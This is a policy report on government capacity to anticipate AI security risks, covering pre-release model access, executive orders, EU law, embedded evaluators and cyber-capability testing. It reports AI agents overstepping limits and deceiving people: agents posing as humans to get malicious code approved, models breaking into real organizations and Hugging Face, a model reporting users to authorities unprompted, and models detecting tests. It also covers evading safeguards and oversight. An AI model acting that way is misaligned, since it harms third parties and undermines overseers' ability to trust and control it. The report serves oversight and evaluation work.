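# How governments can build the capacity to anticipate security risks from advanced AI

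## What governments need to anticipate, and why they depend on AI companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A handful of companies, most of them American, develop these models. Each generation has new abilities, some of which matter for national security. A government that learns of such an ability only after an attack has lost months it could have used to get software patched, warn laboratories or prepare power companies. Anticipatory capacity is a government's ability to learn of a security risk from AI, judge its size and timing, and warn those who can act before harm occurs.

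### The four risks

AI-enabled cyberattack is the risk with the most real-world evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI. In a February 2026 interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that review, pointed to attacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Defenders can use the same tools, and nobody yet knows which side gains more.

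The evidence is less direct for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists that year on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and hands-on laboratory practice, which a written test does not measure, and it is still hard to say how much these obstacles hold people back.

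A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the chips to run them can use the model without the safeguards the company places around it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while running it takes only a few in a single cluster, so a thief avoids nearly all of the cost. The owner can never confirm that every stolen copy is gone. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, consider the leading American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party and warn that securing some of them against state attackers could take years.

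Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this. In early August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that agents running on unreleased versions of two leading models had taken deceptive actions nobody had asked for during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express. One agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The UK AISI case falls well short of loss of control, because the testers noticed and stopped the activity, but it shows some of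 the behavior that could lead to it.

### Anticipating, regulating and responding

Regulation sets rules that developers must follow, while anticipation produces knowledge and warnings and doesn't require the power to forbid anything. UK AISI is the clearest example. It tests models before release and passes its findings to the developers, but it neither approves nor bans the models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Response starts after something has gone wrong. After the August disclosures, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in an NCSC statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

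The three activities overlap. Regulation can help with anticipation by requiring companies to hand over information, as European Union law does for serious incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses one term, "emergency preparedness", for efforts to predict, detect or prevent sudden AI emergencies. Distinguishing the activities is still useful, because many people who object to regulating AI don't object to the government knowing what AI can do.

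### From information to decision

For a warning to be useful, officials have to obtain information about a model, test the model, interpret what the results mean for security, forecast when the danger will reach the outside world, and warn the people who can act. Those people then have to decide what to do. A failure at any step can waste the work done before it.

When a company shares no information about a risk, the government cannot tell whether there is a problem. One developer reportedly received legal advice against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risk because the lawyers feared liability and regulation, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

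Bad testing is arguably worse than no testing, because it produces false reassurance. How a model performs on tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do in use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use. Results depend, too, on what testers check. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of a tester who looks only at whether an agent booked the right flight and so misses a serious mistake it made on the way.

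Interpretation fails when nobody puts together the information a government already has. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 concluded that the US government had held the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but that it was scattered across agencies. The same could happen with AI if a testing center knew that a model could write a certain kind of attack software, an intelligence agency knew who was looking for such software, and the two did not share what they knew.

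Forecasts about AI have often been too slow. Egan and colleagues recall that in 2022 experts and forecasters put the chance of an AI system officially winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad between 2.3% and 8.6%, but Google's system did so. In another survey, most virologists expected no model to surpass a top virology team until after 2030, but o3 had matched such experts by 2025. Officials who planned around either forecast would have prepared too late.

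A failure to warn can look like an ordinary administrative lapse. The US testing center, which has had no permanent head for months, stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. Its staff may still brief officials in private, but that doesn't help hospitals or water companies that can't attend the briefings.

Governments can decide too late even when every earlier step went well. A typical US federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to implementation. According to Egan and colleagues, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days the White House took to produce its AI Action Plan in 2025.

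### Who knows what

Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of Pentagon research. The state had its own experts from the beginning in both cases, but not with modern AI. The private sector owns almost 94% of the computing power in the United States, and the people who best understand the models work for the firms that train them. Those people will usually be the first to see a new ability or a failed safeguard. Companies can also hold internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so a government with only customer access may see only an older generation of models.

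Companies also lack the state's intelligence on which foreign services and criminal groups are active, and its classified knowledge of what makes a weapon work. Anthropic can measure how well its model answers questions about nuclear physics, but it has relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration to help judge whether the answers are dangerous. Some of the government's knowledge is too sensitive to share with companies because it would expose sources or methods. Egan and colleagues call the situation "a public problem in private hands", since the government has the duty to protect but the companies have the technical expertise.

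Commercial incentives make this harder to fix. A company that looks for risks and reports them can appear more dangerous than a rival that stays quiet. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, under prompts that encouraged initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or the press. Several competitors' models behaved similarly in later tests. If companies lose customers by disclosing risks, a government that relies on voluntary disclosure should expect less of it over time.

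Egan and colleagues propose building three capacities. *Situational awareness* is the ability to detect, analyze and understand emerging AI capabilities and risks. It covers most of the chain, from obtaining information to warning. *Policy agility* is the ability to change rules and policies quickly when a risk appears, which is the decision at the end of the chain. *Incident response* is the ability to contain a major AI incident and learn from it. This comes after anticipation, but evaluators can use what investigators learn from one incident to decide what to look for in the next model. The CNAS researchers found that policy agility was the least well provided for. They argue that the AI Action Plan improved the flow of information between agencies but had no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a critical threshold.

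### How the idea developed

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) urged governments to measure AI systems continuously, as they already measure inflation or road traffic, partly to get early warning. It predicted that otherwise the gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen until some product took policymakers by surprise and provoked "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they expected governments to study what any customer could buy and were not seeking privileged access to companies' internal work. Pre-release access of that kind is now central to government testing.

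The UK and the US founded the first state bodies for this work in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Each was called an AI Safety Institute, but both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI was ordered to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control was not among the examples. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still-unreleased models. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI.

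The main bodies are now these:

- CAISSI, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for capabilities that bear on national security.
- UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and researches ways to reduce their risks.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- The US National Security Agency, through its director, determines which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409.
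- The National Nuclear Security Administration, in the US Energy Department, assesses models for nuclear and radiological risks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US civilian networks and critical infrastructure.
- The National Cyber Security Centre gives the UK government and public technical advice on cyber threats.
- The Super Intelligence Force, a US task force under the director of national intelligence, coordinates federal AI policy and, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks.

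Governments have found it easier to set up such bodies than to connect them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries, found the most progress in institutions and organization, and less in incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border risk notification.

### Arguments against building much capacity

When the UK founded its institute, critics said it would slow innovation or spend public money on work companies were already doing. In the US, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn similarly asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies run their own evaluations and also hire outside firms. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since UK AISI caught behavior in unreleased models, but OpenAI and Anthropic found and disclosed comparable behavior in their own tests within weeks. The better answer to the charge of duplication is that companies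 can limit or end an outside evaluator's access whenever they like, and they cannot test against classified knowledge they do not have.

Others fear government overreach. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that broad overregulation encourages centralization and raises the danger that AI will be used for tyranny. When President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI developers report to the government, critics objected that he had stretched a defense power to regulate private industry in peacetime. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects on civil liberties grounds, arguing that treating model safety as a national security matter favors executive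 secrecy and pushes privacy and civil rights aside. These objections apply most strongly to compulsory powers and classified work, and much less to voluntary testing with published results.

A testing center that sees models only because companies allow it, however, has a reason to keep them happy, which raises fears of industry capture. Critics of CAISSI told the Associated Press that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Whittlestone and Clark thought that a lack of public capacity would make this problem worse, because industry would then fund the measurement and shape it to narrow commercial interests.

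Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that AI "resists prediction" because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and abilities can emerge abruptly. They point to Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for influenza and then faced COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. They recommend that officials identify the powers and skills that would help across many different crises, and build those first. Their trial of this method covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about which capabilities to prioritize. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also warns against relying on any single forecast, but still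 recommends a standing function to monitor what AI can do. Testing existing models for dangerous abilities does not require predicting when those abilities will emerge.

### Arguments for building it

Supporters mostly argue that governments need early warning because many of the best defenses against AI-enabled attacks, such as hardened infrastructure and better biodefense, lie outside AI and take a long time to build. Egan and colleagues observe that once a frontier model shows an ability, cheaper, foreign or openly released models reliably show it soon afterwards. The AI Security Institute measured this lag at four to seven months for the cyber skills of two recent open models. Testing today's best closed model therefore also shows what many more people will be able to use within the year.

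Egan and colleagues also argue that people who want AI to advance quickly should want governments to anticipate its risks. A government that can see risks coming can write narrow rules and is less likely to panic after a disaster. Their comparison is with nuclear power. US approvals of new reactors stopped for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although Three Mile Island killed no one. The comparison is loose, since nuclear power also had economic problems.

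Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and argues that some mistakes cannot be undone. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster of chips able to run it, and once its weights are public, no one can recall them. He therefore wants governments to track chips and large training runs now, while most computing power is still in relatively few data centers, so that they can still restrain AI later. He concedes that such monitoring is less useful to governments that will accept much less assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks.

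## Getting access to models before release

A government with no frontier models of its own can test only what developers give it access to. Public access, through the chat window or programming interface that customers use, is the easiest kind to get, but testers learn the least from it. They can find out what ordinary users can do with the product, including with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. But if the model refuses to help with an attack, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill. Attackers also get this access on the same day as the government.

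Testers therefore ask for versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These show the model's underlying ability, which someone who stole the weights would also have. They don't show how well the finished safeguards will hold, so testers need the product version too. Early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, give testers more time, though later training can change how the model behaves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch.

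Internal documents, training data and logs help testers explain a model's test results. Testers can use them to check whether the test questions were in the model's training data, or whether training rewarded the model for hiding mistakes. The logs may include the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But the company chooses what to hand over, and outsiders may not know what to ask for.

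Evaluators are likely to learn more if they work on site. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees directly. They also need enough time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another group then investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days on site in total and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details.

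Site access matters most for models that a company uses only internally. Such a model has no public interface and perhaps no release date, yet staff may use it to help design its successor, and someone could steal it. METR reported in November 2026 that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors. Testing a released product would be unlikely to reveal such a speedup.

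### What US companies agreed to

The US testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, first got access through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These let it test the companies' major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

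CAISI closed much of the second gap in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the instructions of the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. Under the new agreements, government evaluators can test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

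Specialists from other agencies can join CAISI's staff in testing models through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which matters because some of the most useful test questions are secret. A weapons expert may know which answer would save a bomb maker a year of work, but cannot type the question into a company's ordinary system. In a classified setting, the expert can ask the question and judge the reply without showing the company either one.

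The agreements let the company decide what access to give and when. They also tie access to a model's release, so they may leave out models that the company never plans to sell.

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a more formal route for one kind of risk, cyberattack. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in five steps:

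1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, consulting other agencies, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also determines the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. **Designation.** The NSA director makes that determination, a role that some people dispute, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
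3. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
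5. **No licensing.** Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Every step is optional for the developer. The access period is at most thirty days, so a company that offers a week still complies. The period comes before release to partners, which may happen earlier than the public release. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had modest hacking skills. The developer of a powerful internal model could ask for a designation, but the access period is counted back from a planned release, and such a model may never have one.

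A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have set the access period at 90 days instead of 30, and an early version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, interprets the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the lack of criteria could let an administration punish companies it is in conflict with.

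Officials said they finished the framework for these steps by the August 1, 2026 deadline, but they did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. More than ten companies attended, including Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials told them that the tests would not, for now, cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Participants were still discussing whether they needed to meet again to settle details.

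It is not publicly known which companies have joined the White House's AI framework, and attending a briefing on it isn't the same as agreeing to take part. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that outsiders did not know which models it covers. A company that was not at the briefing can't easily decide whether to opt in.

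### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a right to access models without a company's consent. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to assess the company's compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever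 is higher.

The duties of model developers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were already on the market on August 2, 2025 comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that included later dates for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not change the start date of these enforcement powers. The Commission also proposed putting the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

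These powers are stronger than anything in Executive Order 14409, but they do not create a system of testing before release. A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch a general-purpose model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals indicates that a model used only for internal processes may not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks during development and to send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. The EU's member states, not the Commission, run the intelligence services, so the Office has no ready equivalent of CAISI's classified testing.

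The American and European arrangements have different weaknesses. CAISI can examine a model early, with its safeguards off and weapons experts taking part, but only if the company agrees. The AI Office can require access, but may not get it until thousands of people have begun using the model.

### Inspectors and evaluators inside companies

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the US government place its own auditors inside companies whose AI systems have national security implications, with privileged access to security-relevant information. They also wanted an agency to interview employees regularly. In one of their scenarios, a few employees at a leading company believe it is about to take a dangerous step but don't know whom in government to contact, a problem that an on-site auditor would partly solve.

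Their model was the resident inspector of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC began stationing inspectors full time at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A site normally has at least two. Federal rules require plants to give inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years to limit the risk that they grow too close to the people they inspect.

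Inspectors can have access to a hazard and still miss it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, although NRC inspectors were based there. Nobody had put the signs of a leak together in time. An AI inspector would have a harder job in some ways, because a frontier developer can train several new models in a year and the methods for judging them are still in dispute, while a reactor changes little from year to year and its inspectors follow long-established procedures.

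In the autumn of 2026 AI companies began to give outsiders access, but the outsiders came from private organizations. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host evaluators and give them access like an employee's. That month the leading US developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to have independent outsiders check their safety controls. Trump said the accord has moral force but that courts cannot enforce it, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026).

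Anthropic came closer to the NRC model. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

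OpenAI's terms are narrower. On November 16 it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The team can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

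Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that lets outsiders study internal models but limits who sees the results. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement does not provide for sending them to a government. OpenAI also approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

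METR's assessment will cover OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilots fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

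These evaluators differ from resident inspectors in funding and legal authority as well as access. The NRC hires, pays and assigns its inspectors, and regulation gives them the right to enter. METR funds its own work at Anthropic and takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers called for a minimum standard in September. The standard would bar AI companies from owning or governing an evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making its payment depend on the findings.

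Governments would also learn less from these pilots than from their own inspectors. The published reports are redacted, may come out months after the work, and leave out the conversations behind them. Private evaluators may be very good at judging whether a model deceives its developers, but like the companies, they generally lack the state's classified knowledge.

### Whether voluntary access holds when it matters most

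The main objection to relying on consent is that a company with an alarming model has the most to lose by showing it to the government. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme can leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Britain lost access in September 2026, apparently because of the US government rather than company reluctance. The AI Security Institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, the latest in a line of models exceptionally good at finding software flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new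 models until US authorities judged them secure. In October, after lobbying by British ministers, the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

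A British law requiring access might not have helped, since it would have left Anthropic with contradictory orders from two governments. The EU could face the same problem if it used Article 92 to seek access to a model that the US government wanted to keep in the country.

In the United States, the government moved from voluntary access to pressuring companies within weeks. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models with foreign nationals, and the company temporarily disabled both. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the department used no formal test or agreed threshold and apparently acted on a report of a jailbreak. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got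 approval for a broad launch on July 8.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view in June. The scheme's legal basis is weak. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that export-control rules fit AI models well. The government compelled companies anyway, and because no clear law governed how, it did so without published standards and after Anthropic's customers were already using one of the models.

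Opponents of mandatory testing reply that it would slow releases and make companies less candid. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, adds that CAISI already tests models without any new law, and that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. The GPT-5.6 case gives only a rough idea of how long mandatory testing would delay a release, because the 12 days between limited launch and approval came from informal talks rather than a working legal process. Still, a 12-day delay matters when competitors release new models every few weeks.

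Mandatory testing could also make developers less candid, though this is harder to measure. Developers now hand over models with the safeguards off, which is more than many laws would require. If the same test could block a launch, a company would have good reason to supply only what the law listed. But OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and Anthropic supports both mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Both companies can afford a review more easily than a small rival can, so their support is not purely about safety. Still, it suggests that the leading developers don't think a legal duty would end cooperation.

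A government can have a right to see models without a power to approve releases, and most of the feared delay and silence would come from the power to approve. A law could require developers to give government testers a model with its safeguards removed a set number of days before release, while leaving the decision to launch with the company. Developers could then no longer decline to take part, and testers would have less reason to soften bad findings for fear of losing access. The law would not make employees speak freely, and unless the duty began during training, it would miss models that companies never release.

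## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Once a government has access to a model, its testers look for dangerous capabilities, meaning the ability to do something that could cause severe harm or to help a person do it. They give the model tasks that resemble part of an attack and see how far it gets. In one of the best-documented examples, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 on Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

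### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers begin by stating the threat. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that CAISI's draft guidance from early 2026 told evaluators to write down which ability they want to measure and how the results will be used. For the Zero Energy test, the threat was an AI agent that takes over a well-defended company network without human help. UK AISI already had a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) named The Last Ones, but it was small and weakly defended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved it in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

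The next step is to turn the threat into a task. UK AISI spent five months working with SpecterOps, an American security company, to build Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The builders deliberately left no way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. To succeed, a model had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password, which would give it control of the research zone. Testers can check a goal like this with little judgment, because the model either has the right string of characters or doesn't.

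UK AISI then obtained the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

Getting a model's best performance in a test, known as elicitation, takes tools and money. Testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands and see the results, and they set a budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the Zero Energy test, the agents started on a machine with standard hacking tools and network access, but no passwords. They received no guidance beyond the goal. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168 for 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429.

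A human baseline helps officials interpret a model's score. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. For Zero Energy, officials can make a rougher comparison with an older model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. The NCSC's reviewers found no route in, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty because they reviewed a design and did not attack the network.

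Testers also have to judge how far to trust the result. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. At the usual 95% standard, twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. A larger doubt is whether the models would succeed as often on other networks. In *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), Jamison reports that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. More runs on Zero Energy would improve the estimate of the models' success rate on that simulation but would do little to show how they would perform on others.

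Finally, UK AISI reports its findings to developers, who can fix flaws and describe them in the system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. UK AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Alongside them, the NCSC published advice that organizations such as hospitals and water companies can act on. It told British organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, not days.

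### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI tests models on many short cyber tasks and a few long simulations. In spring 2026 it had 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as breaking encryption and taking programs apart to find flaws. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In 2023, the best models passed fewer than 9% of the much easier apprentice-level tasks.

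Pass rates are hard to compare over time because testers keep adding harder tasks. UK AISI therefore also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would need, and fits a curve to the model's success rate across tasks of different lengths. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, which would mean nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

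The direction of the trend is well supported, but its exact speed is less certain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any one model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the test suite had only six tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

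Results on the long simulations come from few attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the simulation, which is often what a government most needs to know, but ten attempts are too few to rank two similar models.

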